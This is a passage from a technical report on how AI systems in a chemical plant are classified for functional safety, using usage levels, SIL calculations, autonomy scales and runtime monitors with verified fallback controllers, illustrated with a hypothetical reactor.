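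ISO/IEC's example for level C is an AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which it can do indirectly. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US, describes an AI that studies maintenance records for a power station's turbine and identifies work the station could skip. With less maintenance, the turbine may shut down unnecessarily more often. Each shutdown can make the reactor shut down as well, which puts an extra demand on its protection. The AI therefore belongs at level C, even though it only gives advice, and about a machine that most people would not consider part of reactor safety.

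For level D, ISO/IEC mention software barriers such as a sandbox, which confines a program to its own part of a computer. They also caution that A2 covers a wide range, from diagnostics on which safety may depend critically to those that are minor contributors among many.

The scheme takes some account of autonomy. Levels A1 and A2 differ in whether automated decisions are possible, as do B1 and B2. But this applies only to decisions within the safety function, such as whether to close the feed valve, so an AI that makes every decision about normal production can still be at level C.

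### Technology classes and the combined table

The second scale, the technology class, describes how far engineers can show that an AI has the properties a safety system needs. In class I, they can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. A formula for the reactor's temperature with three coefficients fitted to past batches would probably qualify, because an engineer can check each coefficient against the known chemistry. In class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods to show that the AI has those properties. In class III, nobody knows of methods that would show this.

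One product can contain components of different classes. ISO/IEC give the example of a neural network that runs on ordinary software libraries. Engineers can review the libraries as class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III. A component's class can also change as engineers learn more about it. If they fully understood how a trained network behaved, they could treat it as class I.

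ISO/IEC combine the two scales as follows.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply existing functional safety standards | Apply existing concepts, plus requirements suited to the usage level | No sufficient set of properties and methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply existing risk-reduction concepts | Apply existing risk-reduction concepts | Apply existing risk-reduction concepts |

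The class III column is stricter than the general principle would suggest. A large model that only advises the operator is outside the trip, at level C, but if nobody can establish its properties, ISO/IEC know of no sufficient way to assure it even there. They do mention that engineers can change the design instead. If engineers separate a hazard from the influence of an AI that had been part of the safety function, they in effect move the AI to level C, where safety depends less on it.

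For class II, the table leaves engineers to work out the requirements. ISO/IEC suggest dividing the AI's creation into three stages: collecting data, extracting knowledge from the data and from people, and producing outputs. For each stage, engineers decide what properties they want, choose methods for achieving them and set criteria for accepting the result. They then have to show that the criteria together meet the plant's general standard for tolerable risk.

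Anyone who has analysed hazards on a chemical plant would recognise part of this work. Suppose the analysis finds that a failed cooling pump, a stuck water valve or a stopped stirrer can lead to a runaway in the reactor. ISO/IEC would have engineers check that the data contain examples of all three, and that the test data cover each one under all reasonable conditions, such as with the vessel nearly empty and nearly full. The examples would need to be numerous and diverse enough, and the AI's answers would have to remain stable under the small variations expected in the readings. ISO/IEC add that even a well-designed data set doesn't guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

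### Learning in service, and automation as one factor

In the table, ISO/IEC allow an AI to keep learning in service only at level D. At every other level, developers have to train the model beforehand and then leave it fixed, because test results describe the model as it was when engineers tested it. Lee and White point out that earlier confirmation of performance can quickly become obsolete if a system changes in response to feedback.

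This restriction does not depend on an AI's level of autonomy. A feed-rate adviser that updated itself after every batch would not fit the table, even though it cannot move a valve. An AI that ran the site's packaging line without supervision could keep learning, as long as nothing it did could affect the reactor's protection. ISO/IEC label the table as an example, and they are less strict in their discussion of automation, where they only call for very careful consideration before anyone uses learning systems at levels A to C. A cautious company would still follow the table by retraining a copy of the adviser away from the plant, testing the copy and installing it as a modification.

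ISO/IEC treat autonomy, which they call the level of automation, as one of several risk factors. They say it affects how much the operator knows about the system's behaviour and what the operator can do to intervene. The other factors are transparency, the complexity of the surroundings and vagueness of the specification, resistance to malicious inputs, the hardware, and the maturity of the technology. They call all of these highly relevant to the classification but give no formula for combining them. A high level of automation is therefore a reason to examine an AI more closely, but doesn't by itself move it from C to A1.

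### What a plant may claim for ordinary control

An AI at level C often runs in the basic process control system, and the standards limit how much credit a plant can take for that system. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of the US committee on these standards since 1994, explains the limits clause by clause in a podcast. Clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511 (2016 edition) treats the control system as a possible cause of accidents and bars analysts from assuming a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour. The baseline's figure of 0.1 a year comes from this limit, which IEC 61508 also sets for other industries.

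Clause 9.3.2 treats the control system as a safeguard. As Kenexis quotes the clause, a plant may claim a risk reduction of at most 10 for such a safeguard, which corresponds to a PFD of 0.1. The first edition, IEC (2003), set the limit just below 10 and required the control system to meet the standard if the plant claimed more.

Both limits are at the edge of SIL 1, so a company that claimed better figures for an ordinary controller would be claiming a SIL without having done the work for one. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, a guide for inspectors, covers functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less, commonly called "sub-SIL" or "non-SIL" by engineers. Companies still have a duty to maintain these functions.

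Marszal, like Beedle, thinks the floor on failure rates is pessimistic, but he defends it partly because companies manage control systems loosely. An operator can switch a loop to manual, and an engineer can often alter it without the formal review that a change to the trip would need. According to Kenexis, a company that wants to claim a lower failure rate has to prove it through detailed analysis and may have to design the loop to a SIL.

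These rules would restrain a tempting argument for AI. Suppose a supplier reports that its AI controller would let the reactor overheat once in 100 years instead of once in ten. With 0.01 dangerous deviations a year, a trip with a PFD of 0.05 would give the same accident rate as before:

0.01 per year × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005 per year

The company could then replace its SIL 2 trip with a cheaper SIL 1 trip. The floor prevents this unless the company builds and assures the controller as a safety system. But the floor is not evidence that the AI fails as rarely as once in ten years. Analysts accept that rate for ordinary loops because experience suggests the real rate is lower. A newly trained controller has no such record, so a company should look for evidence that it meets even this default.

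The factor of ten applies when the AI provides a safeguard of its own. Marszal's example from conventional control is a fired heater, a furnace in which burners heat liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system can turn the burners down to a small flame, which keeps the tubes safe without the long restart that a full shutdown requires. Similarly, an AI on the reactor could slow the feed when it forecast overheating. To claim the factor of ten, the company would have to design this response specifically for that hazard, test and document it, and protect it from tampering and uncontrolled changes. If the same AI also controlled the cooling and had caused the overheating, the company could claim nothing for it.

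Clause 9.3.4 also limits how much of a single accident scenario may depend on the control system. As Kenexis explains it, the limit is two items. In the heater example, the control system contains three: the flow loop whose failure starts the scenario, the high-temperature alarm and the function that turns down the burners. The reactor would have the same problem if its cooling loop, its alarm and an AI that slowed the feed all ran in one control system. Adding the AI might make the plant safer, but the company couldn't take credit for both the AI and the alarm.

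### The mapping on the reactor

With these definitions, we can give both an autonomy label and a usage level to several AI systems that a company might install on or around the reactor.

| What the AI does | Autonomy label | Usage level |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends when to reorder packaging | Advisory | D |
| Recommends a feed rate | Advisory | C |
| Recommends the trip temperature while engineers design the trip | Advisory | B1 |
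| Watches the trip's sensor for drift and alerts technicians | Advisory | A2 |
| Prepares a new feed rate for the operator to accept | Human-in-the-loop | C |
| Adjusts the cooling continuously to save energy | Closed-loop AI | C |
| Runs the packaging line, with no effect on the reactor | Closed-loop AI | D |
| Decides when the trip closes the feed valve | Closest to closed-loop AI | A1 |

An AI labelled advisory can fall into any of four usage levels. One that recommends a trip temperature has as little autonomy as one that recommends packaging orders, but nothing in the baseline calculation would catch a trip set too high. If an AI recommends one bad feed rate, an operator can recover from it, and the trip is there if the operator fails. Conversely, usage level C includes three degrees of autonomy (advice, approval and closed-loop control).

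A closed-loop optimiser is at level C if its mistakes can cause demands on the trip, as they could if it controlled the cooling valve. To put it at level D, the company would need to show that segregation and behavioural limits prevent the optimiser from affecting the safety function. Lee and White suggest using conventional systems to restrict an AI's outputs to a safe range, so that engineers can trust the overall design instead of the AI. On the reactor, simple logic could stop the AI from reducing the cooling below a flow that is adequate in all conditions. But the company would then rely on that logic for safety and would have to give it suitable integrity.

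Whether an AI is at level A1 or C can depend entirely on whether the company claims risk reduction from it. Suppose that an AI recognises the early signs of a runaway and closes a second feed valve of its own. If the company keeps the full SIL 2 trip and claims no risk reduction from the AI, the AI is at level C, which ISO/IEC say includes techniques that clearly provide additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. If the company removes the trip and relies on the AI, the AI is at level A1. The same model closes the same valve without approval in both cases, so its autonomy has not changed.

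SIL is a third measure, and it can't be worked out from the autonomy level or the usage level. The SIL that the trip needs depends on how often dangerous deviations occur, what the other safeguards achieve and how much risk the company will accept. Suppose the company's limit is the baseline result of 0.00005 accidents a year. Removing the approval step from the feed-rate AI raises its autonomy level, but if dangerous deviations stay at 0.1 a year, the trip still needs a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2. If the AI instead remains an adviser, with the same autonomy and usage levels, but its bad advice raises dangerous deviations to one a year, the trip needs a PFD of 0.0005, which is SIL 3.

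A regulator who required SIL 2 for level 3 autonomy would therefore be comparing unlike things. The rule would be too strict for an AI that runs a harmless process and perhaps too lax for one that advises on a dangerous process.

### Why an AI cannot readily be given a SIL

A SIL belongs to a complete safety function, from sensor to valve, so asking for the SIL of an AI is less useful than asking whether engineers can justify putting it inside a function that has to meet one. At level A1 they would have to justify this, and the first obstacle is the specification. IEC requires engineers to write down what a safety function must do before they design it, including its trip points, its response time and the relationship between its inputs and outputs. For the reactor, the specification might be a single sentence requiring the feed valve to close within two seconds of the temperature passing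 a stated limit, and a tester can check the trip against it.

A trained model has no equivalent sentence for each part of its behaviour. ISO/IEC explain that the choice of training data and the score the model is trained to improve take the place of a formal specification. A reviewer can see that developers included 10,000 past batches in the training data, but cannot find a statement of what the model should do if the stirrer stops halfway through a batch. If the model then responds badly, it is hard to say which requirement it has violated.

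Safeguards against different hazards are also hard to separate in a trained model. In ordinary software, one rule can protect against overheating and another against overfilling, and engineers can test each separately. If developers add more examples of overheating to a model's training data, its response to overfilling may change too. ISO/IEC note that engineers cannot be certain what effect the added data had, or test that effect separately for each risk. Conventional testing also works better when the program's structure roughly matches the problem's, which is not the case for most trained models.

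These are systematic failures, so a second copy of the same model would share them. The IEC acknowledges, in a note to its SIL tables, that many systematic causes of failure can only be assessed qualitatively. For ordinary software, the standards address this by prescribing development methods, but this approach is incomplete for most machine learning. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a UK professional body for engineers, says that the methods used to build AI are very different from those the conventional standards recommend. Developers therefore need alternative safety arguments, and the IET finds no agreed norms for them. ISO/IEC report that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

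Lee and White write that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component", and conclude that a system's integrity may have to come from its architecture, meaning the other equipment around the AI. If they are right, engineers cannot avoid the problem by measuring how often the AI fails, as many would like to. The paper has some authority because three regulators produced it jointly, but it is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance, and it includes no analysis to support the claim.

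Taken literally, the claim is too strong. ISO/IEC describe choosing the size of a test set from a target failure rate and a confidence level, which is a way to estimate failure probability. An AI whose true probability of failure on each demand is *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of responding correctly to all *n* independent test demands. To be 95% confident that *p* is below a given value, engineers need enough tests to bring this chance below 5% at that value. That takes 29 tests without a failure for a PFD below 0.1, 299 for a PFD below 0.01 and 2,995 for one below 0.001.

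A company could run 299 tests in an afternoon on a simulator, but the result applies to the plant only if the tests resemble real demands, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. A real demand on the reactor's trip occurs about once in a hundred years, so nearly all the tests would have to be simulated or staged. The engineers would simulate the failures they had thought of, with the sensor noise they expected. If the next runaway began with an unfamiliar impurity in the feed, the 299 successes would be little evidence that the system could handle it. A conventional trip also has to cope with that runaway, but it needs only an accurate temperature reading and a working valve, and engineers can test both directly.

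It is more defensible to say that nobody has an accepted way to show that an AI will fail rarely enough under real conditions. Work from 2026 is consistent with this, including Adelard's doubts about predicting when even a narrowly limited AI will fail. Belliardi also warns that some AI incidents may be impossible to reproduce, so engineers would struggle to tell whether they had fixed the cause or should count the incident towards a continuing failure rate. These problems are less serious for class I. If engineers can read and check the three coefficients in a learned formula, they can assure the formula much as they would any other safety software.

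An AI trip would need large benefits to justify so much trouble. An AI might detect unreacted liquid building up in the vessel before the temperature reached the trip setting, but so might a conventional calculation of the heat entering and leaving the vessel. Lee and White cite the engineering principle that technology should be as simple as possible, so that people can analyse its failures, and suggest that AI may be the wrong choice in some applications.

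### The standards in preparation

The usage levels do not bind anyone yet. TR 5469 is a technical report, which provides information and sets no requirements. India adopted it unchanged as a national standard in June 2024, but it still sets no requirements there. The intended next step is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification, which can contain requirements. IEC is also revising IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010, before the present generation of machine learning.

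Both new documents were unfinished in May 2026, as Belliardi noted, so a company that wanted to put AI in a trip had to argue from standards written without machine learning in mind and from a report that describes methods without prescribing them. The new documents could change the definitions of the levels or attach firm requirements to each, so a company that classifies its systems now would do well to record its reasons for each classification as well as the letter.

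### The operator's task

Most of the AI an operator deals with is at level C. The level is the same whether the operator has an hour or ten seconds to consider a recommendation, and whether or not the AI waits for approval. People who study human error could reasonably object that this classification leaves out what matters most to them. The autonomy scales at least specify what the operator is supposed to do.

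The objection is most serious when the plant's safety case counts on the operator. Suppose an AI on the reactor explains each alarm to the operator and suggests a response. It is not in the trip, so the wording of the usage levels puts it at C. If its explanation of an overheating alarm is wrong and the operator always follows it, the operator no longer corrects nine in ten deviations. The accident rate becomes:

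0.1 per year × 1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year

This is ten times the baseline, with the same usage level and the same SIL 2 trip.

A functional-safety engineer would reply that the company has misapplied the method. The company claims a tenfold risk reduction from the operator's response, so it must account for everything that response needs, just as HSE requires for a safety function's power supply. ISO/IEC point out that the definition of functional safety explicitly covers non-technical measures, which can include an operator's action. Similarly, IEC said in 2003 that if the response to a dangerous fault inside a protection system depends on an operator answering an alarm, the alarm counts as part of the safety system. The company would have to assure the AI's explanations to the same standard as the rest of the response, or show that the operator can respond correctly without them, for example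 by following a fixed instruction to close the feed.

The reply is convincing for tasks that appear in the calculation, but operators also reduce risk in ways that nobody counts. When an operator rejects a dangerous feed rate, the deviation never happens and no alarm sounds. The company may have assumed 0.1 dangerous deviations a year without asking how much that low figure depends on the operator's attention. Lee and White account for this by plotting the significance of an AI's failure against its autonomy. Where failure would be serious and a person can check the output first, they call for a robust way to do so. Where there may be no time to check, either the AI has to work properly or a sturdier system has to deal with its failures.

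A company could find out how much it relies on the operator by estimating what would happen if the operator accepted every recommendation. Suppose the reactor's adviser makes 1,000 recommendations a year and, as in the earlier example, one in 1,000 is dangerous. Unchecked, it would cause one dangerous deviation a year, ten times as many as the calculation assumes from all causes. An operator who rejected nine in ten of the dangerous recommendations would still let through 0.1 a year, doubling the assumed total. For this adviser, it matters whether an operator has to approve each recommendation, and the company should include the operator's checking in its safety case. If only one recommendation in a million were dangerous, the unchecked adviser would add 0.001 deviations a year, and the operator's checking would make almost no difference.

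## The case against giving a system a single level

The reactor's feed-rate adviser has one autonomy level and one usage level, but its work has several parts. It takes readings, turns them into a forecast and picks a feed rate, which the operator then enters. It may do some of these well and others badly, and the operator can check some much more easily than others. Many researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, therefore object to describing the whole system with a single level. Some would give each system several levels, and others would abandon levels entirely.

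### Four functions, four grades

Thomas Sheridan, who helped to write the ten-level scale of 1978, later helped to develop a model in which each part of a task can have a different level of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers propose a level for each function, ask how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skill, and then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

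For the reactor, four illustrative grades are enough:

- 0: the person does the work without the AI.
- 1: the AI helps, but the person does most of it.
- 2: the AI does it, and the person can check and change the result before anything depends on it.
- 3: the AI does it, and the person does not normally check.

The human-in-the-loop version of the feed-rate AI reads the sensors directly (3), displays a forecast (2), proposes a rate that the operator can reject (2), and changes the feed itself once the operator accepts (3). Its profile is 3-2-2-3. This version fell between two levels on the NRC's scale, but grading each function separately avoids that.

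Suppose two suppliers offer advisory systems that recommend feed rates. The operator has to type the rates in, so both systems belong at NRC level 2 and at Adelard's advice level.

| Function | The forecaster | The calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 3: reads forty sensors and silently drops any that look faulty | 1: asks for certain readings, which the operator takes from the gauges |
| Analysing | 2: displays its temperature forecast | 3: works out the heat balance without displaying it |
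| Deciding | 1: shows the likely effect of several feed rates, and the operator chooses | 2: proposes one feed rate, which the operator accepts or rejects |
| Acting | 0: the operator enters the rate | 0: the operator enters the rate |

If two of three temperature probes drift low together, the forecaster may drop the correct one. The operator then sees no sign of a problem in the forecast, although the reactor is hotter than it appears and every option on the screen may be too fast. An operator who reads the gauges for the calculator would notice that they disagree. But if a new catalyst makes the heat balance wrong, the operator can see the forecaster's curve depart from the real temperature, while the calculator gives only a single unexplained number. The forecaster therefore needs to display the readings it dropped, and the calculator needs to show its working. A reviewer who knew only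 that the systems were "advisory" would have no reason to ask for either.

Experiments also suggest that it matters which function a designer automates. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people benefited most in normal conditions when the automation carried out actions for them, but this also made their recovery worse when the automation failed.

### What an AI can do and what it may do

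In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy. It argued that the levels focused designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator achieve a result together. The Board wanted designers to state which decisions and responsibilities belong to the person and which to the machine, and to allow for this division to change between phases of a mission and differ between people in the chain of command.

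One AI system can have different levels of autonomy in different tasks. Suppose an AI at a chemical plant advises the reactor's operator and also schedules next week's batches without asking anyone. The operator would call it advisory, the production planner would call it autonomous, and both would be right. Tight deadlines in the AI's schedule could also push the operator towards faster feed rates than the AI had recommended.

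The first two myths that Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) reject in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* are that autonomy has only one dimension and that levels of autonomy give a sound scientific basis for planning the development of autonomous systems. They distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, the freedom from outside control. A feed-rate AI could have much of one and little of the other. One that may move the valve freely but cannot cope with a failed stirrer is much more dangerous than one that could run every batch but must ask before acting.

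Engineers at ExxonMobil have turned a similar distinction into a company procedure. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives each system two grades. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, an AI that could run an entire operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1, where a person starts every task, to A5, where the AI makes and carries out decisions within policies that people have set. The AI only advises at A2, while at A3 it acts under supervision, and its actions must have a person's approval, be reversible or come with some way of limiting the harm.

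The procedure starts with capability, which sets an upper limit on permission. A C3 system, for example, can have at most A3. The reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable at that level and, if it isn't, lower the level until it is. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

One of Zheng and colleagues' two examples is an assistant for engineers at unconventional oil and gas wells, who have to review about 20,000 written field reports a year. It searches databases and operating procedures, interprets drawings and pump charts, and runs calculations to size equipment. They assess it at C3, so it could have had permission to act under supervision, but the company deployed it at A2, and it sends no commands to physical equipment. A sizing mistake is very hard to correct once the component is down a well, the answers often depend on an engineer's unwritten knowledge,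 and there is no independent record of correct answers to check them against.

The company gave more permission to the other example system, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues rate this system C4 but deployed it at A3. Its output can be compared with the original data and its repairs can be undone, although a faulty repair could corrupt other data. They say the company could move the system down to A2 or back up without reassessing its capability.

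Zheng and colleagues say that an error at A2 is a flawed recommendation, which a human reviewer can catch. But in the oil-well example, one reason for withholding permission was that the recommendations are hard to verify. The engineer's check is therefore weakest in the cases where the company relies on it most, although the built-in physics calculations should catch some errors. The two deployments show how a company can apply the procedure, but they don't test it, since the paper gives no error or accident rates for either system.

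Their capability scale was designed for software agents, and it fits industrial controllers badly. The machine-learning agent that Bye described, which controls the level of a chemical tank, does hardly any reasoning or planning. It would probably be rated C1, which would limit it to A1, where a person has to start each task. But a tank-level controller is useless unless it runs continuously, and its narrow scope makes it testable.

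A system may also need more than one level of permission. Zheng and colleagues cite commands to a chemical process as an example of actions that cannot be reversed. On the reactor, whether a command can be reversed depends on the direction of the change. Nobody can take liquid back out once it has started to react, but an operator can easily restore a feed that the AI has slowed unnecessarily. A sensible company might let the AI slow the feed by itself (A3) but only recommend speeding it up (A2).

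### Kaber's critique and the replies

The fullest debate about levels appeared in 2018 in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which printed an article by the industrial engineer David Kaber and replies from other specialists. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber noted several conceptual criticisms, including that designers should not use some of the levels at all, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they do not address the right design question.

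Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, argues that the levels should be kept but that each needs a description of how people respond to it. A designer could then look up a level's likely effect on performance, workload and awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning had spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of process control when they wrote *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They doubt that finer levels would predict any better than the existing ones, because they suspect that the concept of levels itself is faulty. They point out that most of the experiments supporting it used students on laboratory tasks. In process plants, they say, protections, controllers, scripts and programs are so intertwined that assigning a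 configuration to one step on a scale is speculative.

They also report on two industries that tried levels. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had written strict definitions of levels into their policies for pilots. With experience, these airlines concluded that the definitions were based on a simple ranking that did not exist, since pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. In oil drilling, a technical group on automation had discussed levels over five or six meetings. When one of its members asked a 2014 workshop whether anyone found them useful, nobody did.

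The airline example is the better evidence, because several companies tried the levels in service and then gave them up. But they used the levels to tell pilots how to fly, whereas a regulator would use them to decide how closely to review a design. The drilling example is closer to the hazardous industries, but it depends on one show of hands, as recalled by a critic who was there.

Other replies extend the criticism to profiles. Miller (2017) uses an e-mail filter to argue that a single level misrepresents what a system does, even when analysts apply it only to one stage of one component. On the reactor, an AI might change the feed by up to 2% without asking, seek approval for changes of up to 10% and only suggest larger ones, so no single level for "deciding" would cover all three. According to Kaber's summary of her reply, Naikar objects that levels record who does each task but not who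 is able to do it. If the AI fails at night, it matters whether the operator can still work out a safe feed rate by hand. Sheridan himself doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science, and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, one of two replies that defended levels, argues that "degree of automation", which combines the stages of a task with the level at each stage, can meet some of Kaber's concerns. This brings back a single ranking, but many profiles have no natural order. One profile is clearly more automated than another only if it is at least as high on every function. Four grades for each of four functions give 256 possible profiles, and in about 70% of all pairs, including the forecaster (3-2-1-0) and the calculator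 (1-3-2-0), neither profile meets this condition. Anyone who ranks such a pair has to decide how much each function matters, which could differ from one hazard to another.

Mica Endsley, who studies how well operators understand what is happening around them, defends levels in her reply, *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*. By Kaber's account, she finds levels useful but thinks designers need a broader model that also covers factors such as the interface. In Endsley's slides in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, the designer chooses a level for each function separately, from fully manual to fully autonomous, and also chooses when that level applies. Her defence is persuasive because nobody can design the reactor's AI without deciding whether it waits for approval. But she defends levels as a list of design choices, which gives little support to a regulator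 who wants one number for the whole system.

### Looking for unsafe control actions

Kaber's own review of the debate found that little of this conceptual work dealt with the safety of the whole system. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a safety engineering method that does so without using levels, called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). She and John Thomas explain it in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

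The analysis has four steps. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls the plant, with arrows for commands and feedback. In the reactor's diagram, the operator, the cooling controller and the trip all act on the vessel, while the AI acts on the operator through its recommendations. Next, they consider how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command or keep the plant from carrying out a safe one.

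STPA prescribes four questions for the third step. For changes to the feed rate, they might produce these answers:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example on the reactor |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the plant needs it | The feed continues at full rate after the stirrer fails |
| Someone gives it when it causes a hazard | The operator speeds up the feed while unreacted liquid is building up |
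| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator stops the feed after too much unreacted liquid has built up |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The operator restores the full feed before the earlier liquid has reacted |

An autonomy level can hide the hazard of a late command. Suppose the reactor's stirrer fails while the feed runs at 10 kg a minute. Without mixing, the new liquid lies in a layer and hardly reacts, so the temperature stays normal. If the layer later mixes in, all of it reacts at once. The cooling jacket can remove the heat from at most 100 kg of this liquid, so the feed has to stop within ten minutes of the failure.

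The AI needs four minutes of readings to recognise the problem, and correctly advises the operator to stop the feed. The operator spends three minutes finishing with another alarm, two minutes checking the advice and two minutes making the change. The feed stops after eleven minutes, with 110 kg of unreacted liquid in the vessel. When the temperature finally rises, the trip works, but it only closes a feed valve that is already shut, and the reactor can still run away.

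If the AI needed two minutes to recognise the problem instead of four, the feed would stop in time, but the AI's autonomy level would be the same. Letting the operator accept the advice by pressing a button would save almost two minutes, and the feed would stop with about 90 kg in the vessel. If the AI could stop the feed by itself, it would do so at 40 kg. For this hazard, giving the AI more authority reduces the risk. A simple switch that stopped the feed whenever the stirrer stopped would reduce it even more, and the analysis gives engineers a reason to install one.

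Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, apply a related method to an imaginary AI that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. They trace each point where information passes between the person and the AI and ask how it could go wrong. The failures they find include recommendations that keep changing, that the controller can't understand, or that take too long to understand. They also consider how these failures play out over time. After several incomprehensible recommendations, the controller may start to ignore the AI or, worse, accept its advice without understanding it. One of their remedies is to watch for unusual patterns in how often operators accept recommendations.

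Drawing the control structure also shows when a harmless tool has become part of plant control. Bye gives the example of language models that search old incident reports. He sees no regulatory concern as long as engineers use them away from the control room to learn lessons. But if someone connects the same search to a system that advises operators during a disturbance, he would treat it like any other adviser in the control room.

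STPA takes a lot of work. A modest plant with 15 kinds of command gives 60 questions, and the analysts must consider each one in every important operating condition. The answers depend on how well the analysts know the plant. STPA also gives no probabilities, so the company still needs the conventional calculation to decide whether the trip has to meet SIL 1 or SIL 2. A careful engineer who compared the process safety time with the operator's response time would have found the late advice without STPA. The method mainly ensures that somebody asks about timing for every command.

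### What regulators and buyers would lose

A plant manager, lawyer or inspector can read "advisory, no connection to the valves" in a few seconds. None of them could compare six suppliers as quickly from six control diagrams and several hundred answers about unsafe commands. Zheng and colleagues chose five levels partly for this reason. They expect people to apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it, and legal and risk staff take part in their company's reviews.

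Regulators would also lose a grade they can check from the drawings. If each supplier described its system in its own way, regulators would have to study every design to decide which ones needed closer review.

Most of the criticism need not apply to a short label that records one fact, such as whether the AI's output can reach the plant without a person's approval. The forecaster and the calculator would correctly get the same label, and a regulator could use it to decide which documents to request. The label becomes a problem when someone treats it as a measure of risk and asks for nothing more about either system.

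## The case for changing the AI's authority during operation

Engineers decide before start-up whether an AI needs approval to act, but the conditions that justified their decision can change within a shift. Suppose a reactor's AI may change the feed by up to 10% without approval. Its designers chose that limit for a plant with a working automatic shutdown system, accurate temperature probes and an operator at the desk. If a technician disconnects the shutdown system for a test while the operator is dealing with a leak elsewhere, the AI can still change the feed by 10% without approval.

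A limit fixed at design time either restricts the AI too much in ordinary conditions or gives it too much freedom in the worst ones. The alternative is to adjust the limit as conditions in the plant change. Schneider, Reich and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, make the general argument for this in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024). They point out that engineers could resolve many things that are unknown at design time once a system is running, so they want to move part of the safety assessment to runtime.

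Human-factors researchers have an older version of the idea, called adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during operation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens allowed for it in their four-function model. A common trigger is the operator's workload. When alarms pile up, the machine takes over routine tasks and returns them when the workload falls.

Workload and risk can require opposite changes to the AI's authority. While the operator is busy with the leak, a workload rule would give the reactor's AI more to do, but a safety rule that relies on the operator's supervision would give it less, because nobody is watching. Designers can satisfy both rules by setting the AI's authority separately for each action. The AI could take over slowing the feed, which relieves the operator and usually lowers the risk, but lose its permission to speed the feed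 up.

### From measurement to permission

The software that adjusts the AI's authority, here called the monitor, repeats a short cycle. It measures conditions, estimates the risk, compares the estimate with a set limit, and then grants, reduces or withdraws permission. If the risk is still too high, it hands the plant to a verified controller or brings it to a safe state. On the reactor, it would need four kinds of information:

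- the state of the plant, such as the temperature, how fast it is rising and how much unreacted liquid the vessel holds;
- the AI's confidence, including how closely the present readings resemble its training data;
- the health of the safeguards, such as whether the trip is connected and the probes agree;
- the operator's availability, such as whether anyone is at the desk and how many alarms are waiting.

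Schneider and colleagues assess separately how dangerous the present situation is and how well the system can currently deal with it. Unreacted liquid in the vessel would count towards the first assessment, and a failed probe towards the second. Illustrative rules for the reactor might look like this.

| Condition | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| Trip connected, probes agree, operator at the desk, familiar materials | Change the feed by up to 10% |
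| Operator busy or away | Slow the feed freely, speed it up by at most 2% |
| Probes disagree | Slow the feed, but only recommend speeding it up |
| Unfamiliar materials, or a fault in the monitor | Nothing; a conventional controller takes over at a low feed rate |

Reducing the AI's authority removes only the AI's share of the risk. The baseline calculation gave 0.00005 accidents a year with a trip that fails once in 200 demands. While the trip is disconnected, it fails every time:

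0.1 per year × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 per year

During the test, the accident rate is 0.01 a year, which is 200 times the baseline. If the AI's feed increases cause half of all dangerous deviations, forbidding them only lowers the rate to 0.005 a year, and a monitor with a strict limit would still have to stop the feed altogether. But the test might last only four hours, which even at the full rate would add about 0.0000046 to the probability of an accident, or 9% of what the baseline allows for a whole year. The company therefore has to decide whether its limit applies to each moment or to the yearly total, because the same test can exceed the first limit and stay within the second.

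### A simple controller in reserve

The monitor needs a dependable controller to switch to. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for this purpose in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and decision logic that chooses between them. The complex controller runs the plant only while the simple one could still recover from anything the complex one does. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

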